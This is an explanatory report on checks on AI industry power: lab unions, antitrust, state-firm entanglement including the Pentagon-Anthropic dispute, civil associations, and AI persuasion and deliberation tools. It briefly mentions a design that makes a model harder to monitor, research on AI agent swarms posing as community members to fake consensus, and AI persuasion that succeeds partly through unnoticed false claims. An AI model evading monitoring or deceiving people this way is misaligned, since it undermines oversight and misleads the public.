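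A union drive at Google DeepMind in London is a better test, because the staff want something management does not want to give. Many object to military uses of their work and want the right to refuse such projects on ethical grounds. On 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the body that settles such disputes in Britain, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. The union would cover about 1,000 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google DeepMind replied that it respected employees' right to choose and had acted in good faith.

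A vote in favour would not settle what the union may negotiate about. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that the company's lawyers want to limit bargaining to matters such as hours and holiday pay. Publicity has already led the company to look at changing an employment agreement that barred staff from criticising DeepMind for life. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned over the military contracts, had published the agreement. She thinks petitions were too weak. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

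Strikes could also address the competitive pressure that the July letter describes. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* imagines OpenAI's managers ordering researchers to adopt a design that makes a model harder to monitor, on the grounds that Anthropic will otherwise do it first. The researchers could refuse and ask their counterparts at Anthropic to do the same. The essay argues that agreements between unions face less antitrust scrutiny than agreements between companies. American law protects strikers from dismissal only when the dispute concerns working conditions, but the essay argues that top researchers are too valuable to fire anyway.

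That protection will last only as long as the researchers are hard to replace. OpenAI estimates that its agents already do many of the shorter research tasks on their own, but researchers' leverage need not decline at the same pace. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and AI takes over half their tasks. If the rest of the lab's work depends on the remaining tasks, such as choosing which experiments to run, 500 people can now stop all of it, and 500 are easier to organise than 1,000. Once AI can choose the experiments too, a strike will no longer stop the work. Researchers might therefore have the most leverage shortly before they lose it altogether, which supports the view of some DeepMind employees that they should organise now.

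It is less clear whose interests researchers would use that power to serve. They are well paid and often own shares in their employers, which is one reason only 3.7% of Americans in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union. A long pause in development could cost them a lot of money. The July letter suggests that many would accept some of that loss, but signing a letter is much easier than giving up a year's pay.

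### Competition authorities

Competition authorities can demand documents, go to court to block a merger and seek orders against unfair conduct, whether or not a company needs anything from them. The difficulty is acting in time. Narechania and Sitaraman expect antitrust cases to take years and to deal with one abuse at a time, and courts have narrowed the relevant law over the past four decades. Narechania and Sitaraman would prefer rules that apply in advance, which could require a cloud company to serve all AI developers on equal terms or bar it from owning one. They think the industry's basic structure is stable enough for such rules, even though the models change quickly.

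Companies can also get much of what they want from a merger without buying the other firm. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the AI startup Inflection, and paid the startup $650 million for a licence. Nvidia's 2025 deal with Groq also combined a licence with hiring engineers. Both deals attracted officials' attention, but only after the engineers had moved.

The FTC's latest investigation of the large AI developers concerns risks to consumers, not market power. The agency confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, distinguishes this investigation from the 2024 inquiry into partnerships with cloud companies. In mid-October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and marketing, and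 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. The documents could reveal much that outsiders cannot now see, but a finding that a company misled its customers would not change who owns the chips, clouds and models.

Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* also notes that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on a White House AI task force that seems more concerned with American leadership than with regulation. He could still enforce the law vigorously, but his two jobs may call for different decisions.

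The Justice Department's inquiry into Nvidia bears more directly on market power. It began under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. Trump has disclosed owning Nvidia shares, although NDTV reports no indication that he is involved. Officials have asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a "fundamental distribution point" for AI and use it to harm competitors. The companies do not expect to complete the purchase until 2027, so the department can still go to court before Nvidia takes control of the site. Acting before then would be much easier than separating the two businesses afterwards.

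## Economic and political power: their separation and fusion

The Justice Department can go to court to stop Nvidia from buying Hugging Face, but in August 2025 the Trump administration also asked Nvidia for 15% of its revenue from some of the chips it sold to China. A government that earns money from a company's sales has less reason to restrain it, and a company that needs the government's permission to sell has more reason to comply with its requests. If this goes far enough, the result is *state–firm fusion*, in which government and leading firms share ownership, personnel, revenue or aims so fully that neither can check the other.

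### Why keep them apart

The economist Milton Friedman thought people could oppose a government safely only if someone other than the government could pay them. His *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) gives the example of Dalton Trumbo, a screenwriter whom the Hollywood studios stopped hiring in 1947 over his communist ties. Trumbo kept selling scripts under other names, and one of the scripts won an Academy Award in 1957. Friedman also argued that radicals needed only a few rich backers to start a magazine, while under socialism they would have to ask the government they wanted to replace. In the essay version, on Liberty Fund's *Friedman on Capitalism and Freedom* website, he calls competitive capitalism "a necessary though not a sufficient condition" for political freedom, because it lets economic power offset political power.

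The studios that blacklisted Trumbo were private companies, however, and they acted after a congressional committee had begun investigating Hollywood. He found work because some smaller producers ignored the blacklist. The protection Friedman described depends on having many independent employers, and an industry with only three or four would give a dissenter little protection.

Friedman mainly wanted to keep the government out of the economy, while the philosopher Michael Walzer also wanted to keep money out of the rest of society. In "Liberalism and the Art of Separation" (1984), Walzer described liberalism as "a world of walls" (quoted in The New York Sun's *Between Liberalism and Leftism*) that separate church from state and state from market, each making people freer. But he thought the wall around the market was unfinished, because it stopped officials from running businesses but didn't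 stop the rich from buying political influence. In his wider theory of justice, as The New York Review of Books explains it, success in one part of life should not bring domination in another. Sharon's *Sphere transgressions* (2024) applies this idea to the largest technology companies as they expand into other parts of society. A company may deserve its profits from cloud computing without deserving a say in how hospitals treat patients. Friedman saw rich backers as a safeguard, but by Walzer's standard they may be using money where it doesn't belong.

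Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast explain in *Violence and Social Orders* (2009) how the separation of economic and political power sustains itself. Through most of history, they argue, rulers kept the peace by giving powerful people privileges, such as trading monopolies, that a civil war would destroy. Only the well connected could form lasting organisations. In what they call an "open access" society, anyone can start a company or a political party, and each freedom protects the other. If a government favours its friends in business, the losers can organise to vote it out. If a party loses an election, its supporters still have jobs and money that the winners don't control.

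In the early nineteenth century, New York's legislature chartered banks one at a time, so the governing party could reserve charters for its supporters. A law of 1838 let anyone who met its conditions open a bank. The AI industry could move in the opposite direction if only companies on good terms with the government could get chips, electricity or export licences. Political competition would then suffer too, because fewer wealthy people could risk supporting the opposition.

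Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, doubted that economic and political power had ever been separate. Politicians need jobs and growth to win elections, but they cannot order a private company to build a factory, so they have to offer it incentives. Businesspeople therefore get tax cuts and lighter rules that nobody else could get without a campaign. Lindblom's *Politics and Markets* (1977) calls this the "privileged position" of business. It is an implicit check of the kind Kulveit and colleagues describe, except that companies hold it over the government. If AI makes workers less necessary but leaves politicians dependent on investment, workers will lose their implicit check while companies keep theirs.

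Business often loses political fights, which is an objection to Lindblom's argument. Congress passed strict laws on air pollution and workplace safety in 1970 despite opposition from much of industry. Lindblom's argument explains why business starts with an advantage better than it predicts who wins. It is strongest when a company can easily take its investment elsewhere.

### How the two become entangled

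Entanglement has several channels, and a government can be the stronger side in one while it depends on the same company in another.

| Channel | What the state gains | What the firm gains | Who is likelier to capture whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership stake | Votes or a say in strategy | An owner that loses money if regulators act | Depends on the voting rights |
| Revenue sharing | Income, and a firm that needs permission | Officials who want its sales to grow | The firm, if the payments matter to the budget |
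| Procurement | The threat to cancel | The threat to withhold the product | Whichever is harder to replace |
| Security dependence | Power to blacklist or deny clearances | Control of a system the military relies on | The state, if it has other suppliers |
| Exchange of personnel | Technical knowledge | Friends in office and early news of plans | Usually the firm |
| Rules written with the regulated | Expertise it lacks | Rules that suit it | Usually the firm |

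The US government's purchase of shares in the American chipmaker Intel is a clear case of state ownership. On 7 August 2025 President Trump demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, over his business ties to China. Tan kept his job, and on 22 August Intel announced that the government would buy 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share. The money came from grants that the government had already awarded Intel but not yet paid.

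According to Intel's announcement, the US government would take no seat on the board and, with limited exceptions, would vote as the board recommended. These terms protect Intel's managers from other shareholders more than they help officials run the company. The government also received the right to buy another 5% of Intel if the company gave up majority control of its chip-manufacturing business, which discourages a sale that officials might dislike. Intel warned investors in a securities filing that having the government as a large shareholder could hurt its business abroad, where it made 76% of its sales in 2024.

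The stake gives the government only a small financial reason to go easy on Intel. If a regulator's decision cost the government half of what it paid for the stake, the loss would be about $4.5 billion, less than 0.1% of its annual spending. Embarrassment may be a stronger motive, since a president who has boasted of an investment won't want his own officials to damage it. The timing of the deal matters more than either motive, because Intel agreed to it in August, two weeks after the president attacked its chief executive, and other companies could conclude that the attack pressured Intel into agreeing.

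The payments on chip sales to China create a sharper conflict, because the government limits these exports to protect national security. A payment to the Treasury doesn't make a dangerous chip safer to sell, and there is no security reason to demand one for a safe chip. Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that officials expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue from licensed sales of its H20 chip, but that no regulation yet required this. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25%. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a court might not allow such payments, but a company that needs the licence has little reason to challenge them.

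People also move between government and industry. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve, among them the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir and the chief product officer of OpenAI. The Army gets advice from people it could not easily hire, and the executives may learn early what the Army wants to buy. Four part-time officers are weak evidence of capture on their own, and the FAA's reliance on Boeing's employees was a more serious case.

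### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute still before the courts involves both procurement and security dependence. The US military began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War.

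In January 2026 the Pentagon asked to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow their use for domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman as saying that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two sides disagreed mainly about who could stop the military if it later changed its mind.

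The government did much more than switch to another supplier. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 27 February and 3 March President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told every federal agency to permanently stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The ban on contractors threatened the protection that Friedman had relied on. A company that loses a government contract can usually survive on private customers, but many of the largest are also defence contractors.

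Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August the California court ruled that the designation under one law was unlawful and that it was an unconstitutional attempt to punish Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. It called the government's record "slim". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

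Part of the difference lies in the wording of the laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system, while the second covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The appeals court accepted that a supplier could be a risk without meaning any harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court cited one incident in which Claude would not answer questions from an agency's researchers and another in which Anthropic objected that a possible department operation would break the company's terms of use. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the second law also required malicious intent.

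The courts also disagreed about motive. The appeals court agreed that the Constitution protected Anthropic's public statements but found that the failed negotiations, not the statements, had caused the designation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that this contradicts the California court's finding of retaliation. Under the appeals court's reasoning, a supplier may criticise the government, but the government may still blacklist it for insisting on a contract term that reflects the criticism.

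The law firm asks whether a logistics company would become a supply chain risk by refusing to send its staff into a war zone without protection. Judges would probably find ways to distinguish some of these cases. But Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, two of the judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI models was itself a reason for concern. All frontier models are unpredictable to some degree, so this reasoning could let the department exclude any frontier developer.

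On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court for a rehearing (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a supporting brief from 17 former senior officials who served under presidents of both parties. They noted that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he formally made it, and argued that he had found the reasons afterwards. They also warned that the ruling would discourage other developers from setting safeguards. On 18 November, the government asked the court to deny the petition (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full courts seldom grant rehearings, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this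 one probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

So far the state has shown it can hurt Anthropic badly without getting what it asked for. The California injunction still blocks the broader measures, but the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts and make contractors remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Anthropic has kept its two limits, and the Pentagon remains interested in Anthropic's Claude Mythos model for cybersecurity. If competitors accept the terms Anthropic refused, however, the Pentagon will need Claude less, and the next company to consider refusing will know what harm it risks.

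### How China's government influences technology firms

China's Communist Party has never accepted that private wealth should be a counterweight to its power. Chinese company law requires firms to provide the conditions for Party organisations to operate inside them. The state also invests directly. In May 2024 it set up the third phase of its semiconductor fund, with capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) from the finance ministry, state banks and other public investors.

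The size of a state's stake in a company is a poor guide to how much control comes with it. In April 2021, an investor linked to the Chinese internet regulator bought 1% of the main domestic subsidiary of ByteDance, the private internet company that created TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. ByteDance says this has no effect on its business outside China. The US government owns about 10% of Intel but has no director on its board.

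The Chinese state also has stronger ways to enforce its wishes. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Days later the authorities halted the stock-market listing of Ant, the payments and lending company he controlled, which would have been the largest in history. The following April they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position. The regulators had legitimate reasons to worry about Ant, which arranged enormous numbers of loans while lending very little of its own money. But a company in Ant's position had no realistic prospect of asking a court to decide whether the speech had been the real reason, whereas Anthropic could ask two courts, one of which agreed with it.

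In China, too, the dependence runs both ways. After several years of slower growth, Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs, including Jack Ma, in February 2025 and promised to support private business. Even a government that can humble any company still needs companies to invest, a problem Lindblom would have recognised. That need gives Chinese firms some influence over economic policy but almost none over the Party's hold on power, and ordinary citizens cannot use that influence to protect themselves.

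### Is America close to fusion?

If the government and the industry had fused, they would not have spent most of a year suing each other. Anthropic's case also drew in much of organised society. The Industry Trade Associations (2026) filed a brief on its side, and the ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) sought permission to support it. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Catholic theologians and the former CIA director Leon Panetta joined them in October. Companies afraid of the government might have stayed silent, although a trade association lets its members object without putting their own names first.

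Another public quarrel, between Elon Musk and Donald Trump, ended differently. Each side could have done the other serious damage, but neither went through with it. Musk left his post in the Trump administration in May 2025 and attacked the president's budget bill a few days later. Trump suggested cancelling the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire its Dragon spacecraft, which NASA was using to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, but withdrew the threat within hours. The government went on buying from SpaceX.

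Mutual dependence like this prevents the government from simply commanding the company, but it also makes the government a weak regulator. An official who wanted to penalise SpaceX would have to consider how NASA would reach the space station. Economic and political power can therefore be closely fused even when the two sides quarrel in public, because they can fight over who is in charge and still be unable to restrain each other on behalf of anyone else.

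Elections separate economic and political power more reliably. A company that ties itself closely to one president may become a target under the next, so a cautious company keeps some distance from both parties. But a new president inherits the old one's tools, including the government's Intel shares, and would also inherit a court ruling that let the government blacklist domestic suppliers. The former officials who backed Anthropic warned that the ruling would let "this and future administrations" punish companies that fell out of favour.

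On this evidence, the United States has several of the channels through which economic and political power can fuse, but the two have not fused. The courts do the most to keep them separate, so much depends on whether companies are willing to sue. Intel accepted new terms for money the government had already awarded it, and Nvidia did not go to court over the revenue demand.

### The case for close state involvement

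Some advocates of deeper state involvement in AI believe that separation would leave too much power in private hands. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* says that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. A supplier that can withhold or alter a critical system creates a danger even if it means no harm. In a post quoted by MeriTalk, acting attorney general Todd Blanche similarly argued that operational control of the military does not belong to a technology company.

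This argument is serious because nobody elected Anthropic's managers, and soldiers should not have to find out during an operation what their software won't do. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that in April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation, weighing the "contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military supplies during a war.

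The argument justifies refusing to buy Claude, and perhaps keeping it out of weapons that contractors build for the Pentagon, but not barring contractors from using it for unrelated business. It also depends on voters and Congress being able to hold the military to account, which is difficult if they cannot see how it uses AI. Congress could settle the matter better than either side by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. The limits would then come from elected officials, and the military would not have to negotiate them with each supplier.

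Safety gives the state other reasons to work closely with AI developers. Companies need governments' classified knowledge about weapons to test whether a model could help someone build one. Governments can also help protect models from foreign spies, which few companies could do alone. Inspectors also learn little without close access to a developer, as METR's dependence on Anthropic's cooperation suggests.

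None of this work requires the government to own shares in a developer or take a percentage of its sales. The United States learned a similar lesson from nuclear power. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated its safety, and critics complained that promotion came first. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave regulation to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose inspectors still work inside the plants. The industry continued to influence its regulator, so the split did not eliminate regulatory capture, but the officials who could shut down a reactor were no longer also responsible for getting more built.

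## Associations and social capital as a source of society's strength

The civil-liberties groups and trade associations that supported Anthropic in court already had members, staff and lawyers when the dispute began. Opposition to a government or a company often starts in groups that people joined for other reasons. AI can now do much of the work that members of such groups used to do for one another, so it matters what the members gained by doing it themselves.

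### How a club becomes a political force

On Thursday 1 December 1955, police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested Rosa Parks for refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. That night Jo Ann Robinson, a college teacher who led the Women's Political Council, printed tens of thousands of leaflets calling for a boycott. Ministers repeated the call in church on Sunday. On Monday nearly all the city's Black passengers, who made up most of the bus company's customers, stayed off the buses. They continued the boycott for more than a year, using a car pool that their churches helped to run and pay for.

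Members of these groups knew how to run a meeting and look after money. They got their news from people they believed and could gather in places the city government didn't control. They also trusted one another enough to start walking to work without knowing how long the boycott would last. *Social capital* is the name for such networks, trust and habits of cooperation. The boycott cost the bus company a lot of money, but the city held out until the federal courts ruled against segregated buses.

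Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who toured the United States in 1831, thought democracies depended more than other societies on their citizens' ability to form associations. A lord could get things done by commanding his dependants, but the citizens of a democracy were equals and individually weak. He called knowing how to combine "the mother of all other forms of knowledge", in a passage that the political scientist Sheri Berman (1997) quotes in *Civil Society and the Collapse of the Weimar Republic*. He also warned that if the government took over the work of associations, citizens would lose the habit of forming them and need the government even more.

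Robert Putnam tested a version of this idea in Italy, which had set up regional governments across most of the country in 1970. In *Making Democracy Work* (1993) he rated all 20 governments on measures such as how promptly they passed a budget and how many day-care centres they provided. He compared the ratings with a measure of civic life that included the number of sports clubs and cultural associations, newspaper readership and referendum turnout. The regions with the most civic life, mainly in the north and centre, had much better governments, and Putnam traced the difference back to the Middle Ages.

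Good government may also make it easier to run a club, and 20 regions are too few to separate cause from effect with much confidence. Some critics credited the Communist Party, which governed several of the best-run regions, but a later test that controlled for the party's strength supported Putnam's explanation. Putnam studied governments that were trying to provide services, so his findings are weaker evidence on whether a choral society helps people resist a government that is trying to dominate them.

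Elinor Ostrom asked when people can cooperate without an owner or an official in charge. *Governing the Commons* (1990) compared groups that had shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems, some of them for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter, a limit their neighbours could easily check. The groups that lasted generally had a clear membership, rules that suited local conditions, and a way for members to change those rules. Members, or people answerable to them, watched for cheating. The groups punished first offences lightly and had inexpensive ways to settle quarrels. Governments let them organise, and the larger systems were built up from smaller ones.

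A strike poses a similar problem, because each worker would like the others to take the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker values taking part in a successful strike at 10 but loses 20 if so few join that the employer can sack them all. Taking part also costs *c* in time and trouble. If *p* is the chance that enough others will join, striking is worthwhile when

10p − 20(1 − p) − c > 0, which means p > (20 + c)/30

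If *c* is 4, the worker has to be more than 80% sure that the others will turn up. If better organisation cuts *c* to 1, 70% is enough, but even with *c* at zero the worker has to be about 67% sure. A union helps with the paperwork, but it probably helps more by raising *p*, since people who have worked together for years know who will turn up.

### The clubs of Weimar Germany

After the Second World War, Hannah Arendt, William Kornhauser and others argued that totalitarian movements drew their support from lonely, uprooted people. On that theory, more clubs would have protected Germany from Hitler. Sheri Berman argued that Germany already had plenty of clubs and that they helped destroy its first democracy, the Weimar Republic. She wrote in *Revisiting "Civil Society and the Collapse of the Weimar Republic"* (2021) that socialists, Catholics and nationalists each had their own hiking groups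 and bird-watching clubs, which deepened the divisions between them.

In the 1928 election the Nazi Party won 2.6% of the vote. Four years later it was the largest party. The Depression and the feeble response of other parties were major causes, but the Nazis had also begun to recruit people who belonged to many associations and could speak for the party in all of them. Rudy Koshar, whose history of the town of Marburg Berman draws on, identified at least 200 Nazis there before Hitler took power, who together held 375 memberships in other groups. About a quarter of the town's voluntary groups had a Nazi member.

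The Nazi Party captured some organisations outright. The Reichslandbund, an association farmers had built to defend their interests, had 5.6 million members at the end of the 1920s. Walther Darré, the Nazis' agricultural organiser, placed supporters in its lower ranks and then targeted its leadership. By 1932 one of its four presidents was a Nazi, and it endorsed the party in that year's elections.

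Berman acknowledged the difficulty of resting an argument on one country. Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017), in *Bowling for Fascism*, compared towns within Germany. They used 1920s city directories to count 22,127 associations in 229 towns and cities, leaving out political and religious groups. From a sample of Nazi membership cards, they identified 9,169 people in these places who had joined the party between 1925 and January 1933. Towns with an above-median number of associations per head had 27% more people join, relative to their population. After adjusting for population and the shares of Catholics and blue-collar workers, they found that people joined at least 15% faster in towns where association density was one standard deviation higher.

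Satyanath and colleagues also checked whether the link between clubs and Nazi Party entry arose because nationalist towns had more clubs. They looked at how many associations each town had in the 1860s, many of which dated back to the democratic revolution of 1848, whose supporters had little in common with the Nazis. Towns with more associations in the 1860s also had higher rates of Nazi Party entry. This makes nationalism a less likely explanation, though the number of old clubs could still be correlated with some other feature of a town that nobody recorded.

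The link between associations and Nazi Party entry depended on how stable the state government was. Outside Prussia, in states with unstable governments, towns with one standard deviation more associations had 0.44 standard deviations more Nazi Party entry. In states with stable governments, there was almost no link. The two groups contained only 58 and 48 towns, but chance alone would produce such a difference less than 2% of the time. Within Prussia, which had one of the more stable governments, the link was small and not statistically significant.

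Satyanath and colleagues suggest that people in stable states had more reason to trust democracy. Prussia's government also cracked down on paramilitaries, banned political uniforms and for long periods stopped Hitler from speaking, so policing may explain part of the result. Either way, the effects of an organised society depend on the kind of state it faces. Acemoglu and Robinson model societal capacity as one quantity, whether people use it to defend a democracy or end one.

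In 2021, Berman proposed encouraging associations that bring people together across political divides. The German data offer only modest support for this idea. Chess clubs, which anyone could join, predicted entry into the Nazi Party as well as exclusive gentlemen's clubs did. The link was somewhat weaker for the open clubs, but the difference was not statistically significant in most comparisons.

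### Machines that help people agree

AI can take over much of an association's routine work. A tenants' group whose members speak five languages can hold a meeting without hiring interpreters, and a small charity can draft a response to a 300-page regulation. In the strike example, this reduces *c*.

Researchers have also asked whether AI can help members settle their disagreements. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind's Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher of public debate. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts several group statements, a second predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft, and the system presents the one with the best predicted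 support. Members then criticise it, and the system revises it.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators just over 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Groups also ended up less divided than they began. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) notes that the first statements gave majority and minority views roughly their due weight, while the revised ones gave the minority more than its share. That may help keep a minority in the group, but the majority might object if it noticed.

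*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises the argument of one critic, Volpe, who doubts that deliberation should aim at consensus and says that Habermas did not think so either. A union about to negotiate needs to know how many members would strike over pay and how many over working hours, and a carefully balanced statement can hide this. Pol.is, an older system, may suit the union better. Participants vote on one another's statements, and the software groups people who vote alike, so everyone can see where the disagreements are.

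*Habermolt* (2026) points out that such systems save time for the mediator but not for the members, who still have to read, write and come back. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate for them. Like the digital twins that Bullock and colleagues imagine, these representatives would do little for *p*, because when two members' representatives agree, neither member learns whether the other would join a picket line.

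### Company without other people

People learn to trust each other through contact, so an AI that replaces human company could weaken associations without anyone intending it. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam improved students' mood but reduced loneliness no more than the journal did.

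The chatbot, Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to return empathy when it came from a person. Ruo-Ning Li, the lead author, suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. If she is right, this would matter for politics, because someone whose neighbour has driven them to hospital will probably go to a meeting when that neighbour asks. A chatbot doesn't need favours, and its help doesn't leave anyone owing one.

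Other experiments found benefits from chatbots, or at least no harm. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* found that a session with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and that the relief came after each use over a week. These results describe how people feel just after a chat, so they don't contradict the Canadian finding about loneliness two weeks later. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned people to talk to the companion app Replika or play word games for three weeks. The trial had 183 participants and found no overall effect on their loneliness or relationships with other people, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), and the word games proved more habit-forming than Replika.

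Chatbot use may take longer than three weeks to change someone's social life. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot platform Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, users whose intensity of use was one standard deviation higher spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The link between chatbot use and time with others is fairly weak, and because the study measured both in the same survey, it cannot show which came first.

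*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year to test whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or the reverse. People who felt less socially connected went on to use chatbots more. Chatbot use predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but not on a broader measure of connection. So far, the evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is about as good as the evidence that chatbots make people lonely. Loneliness is also only a rough guide to social capital, since a person can have a close family and belong to no associations. It would be more useful to know whether heavy chatbot users drop out of clubs and unions.

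### One person pretending to be a crowd

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comment on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry had generated 8.5 million of the fake comments, and a 19-year-old student who supported the rules had used software to submit 7.7 million under invented names.

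Those fakes were crude, and many repeated the same text. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that groups of AI agents could now join online communities, imitate their members' behavior and create a false impression that most people agree. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies the idea to Africa, adds that an operator could give each persona the cultural and political marks of a local insider. The agents could answer criticism and build credibility over months. Neither paper measures what any swarm has done.

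Real groups may suffer even if nobody believes the fake ones. If one in every 100 people who care about an issue writes to a minister, 10,000 letters suggest that a million people care. Once a single person can send 10,000 different letters for a few dollars, the minister has an excuse to ignore all of them. The same doubt can spread inside a movement. A worker who thinks half the enthusiasts in the union's chat group may be software will lower *p*, and if *p* drops from 75% to 60%, the worker won't take part, however easy AI has made it to do so.

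Groups that meet in person are much harder to fake than online ones. Satyanath and colleagues mention Emil Wissner, a Marburg salesman who had been active in two gymnastics clubs since 1904. He joined the Nazi Party in 1929 and won it many new members through the clubs. His influence depended on having taken part in person for 25 years. An AI persona can acquire a long posting history, but it cannot attend a club's meetings.

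### AI against professional persuaders

Associations also have to win over people who don't yet belong to them, and AI is already very good at persuading people in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The figures below are shifts in agreement relative to a chat about an unrelated topic.

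| Persuader | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI, in the first two experiments | 13.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but the AI was still more persuasive. When it was slowed to human speed and limited to messages as short as the debaters' own, it did no better than the coached debaters. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were poor at noticing which claims were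 false.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. A small campaign that can't afford canvassers might benefit from AI more than a large campaign would. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI developers could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

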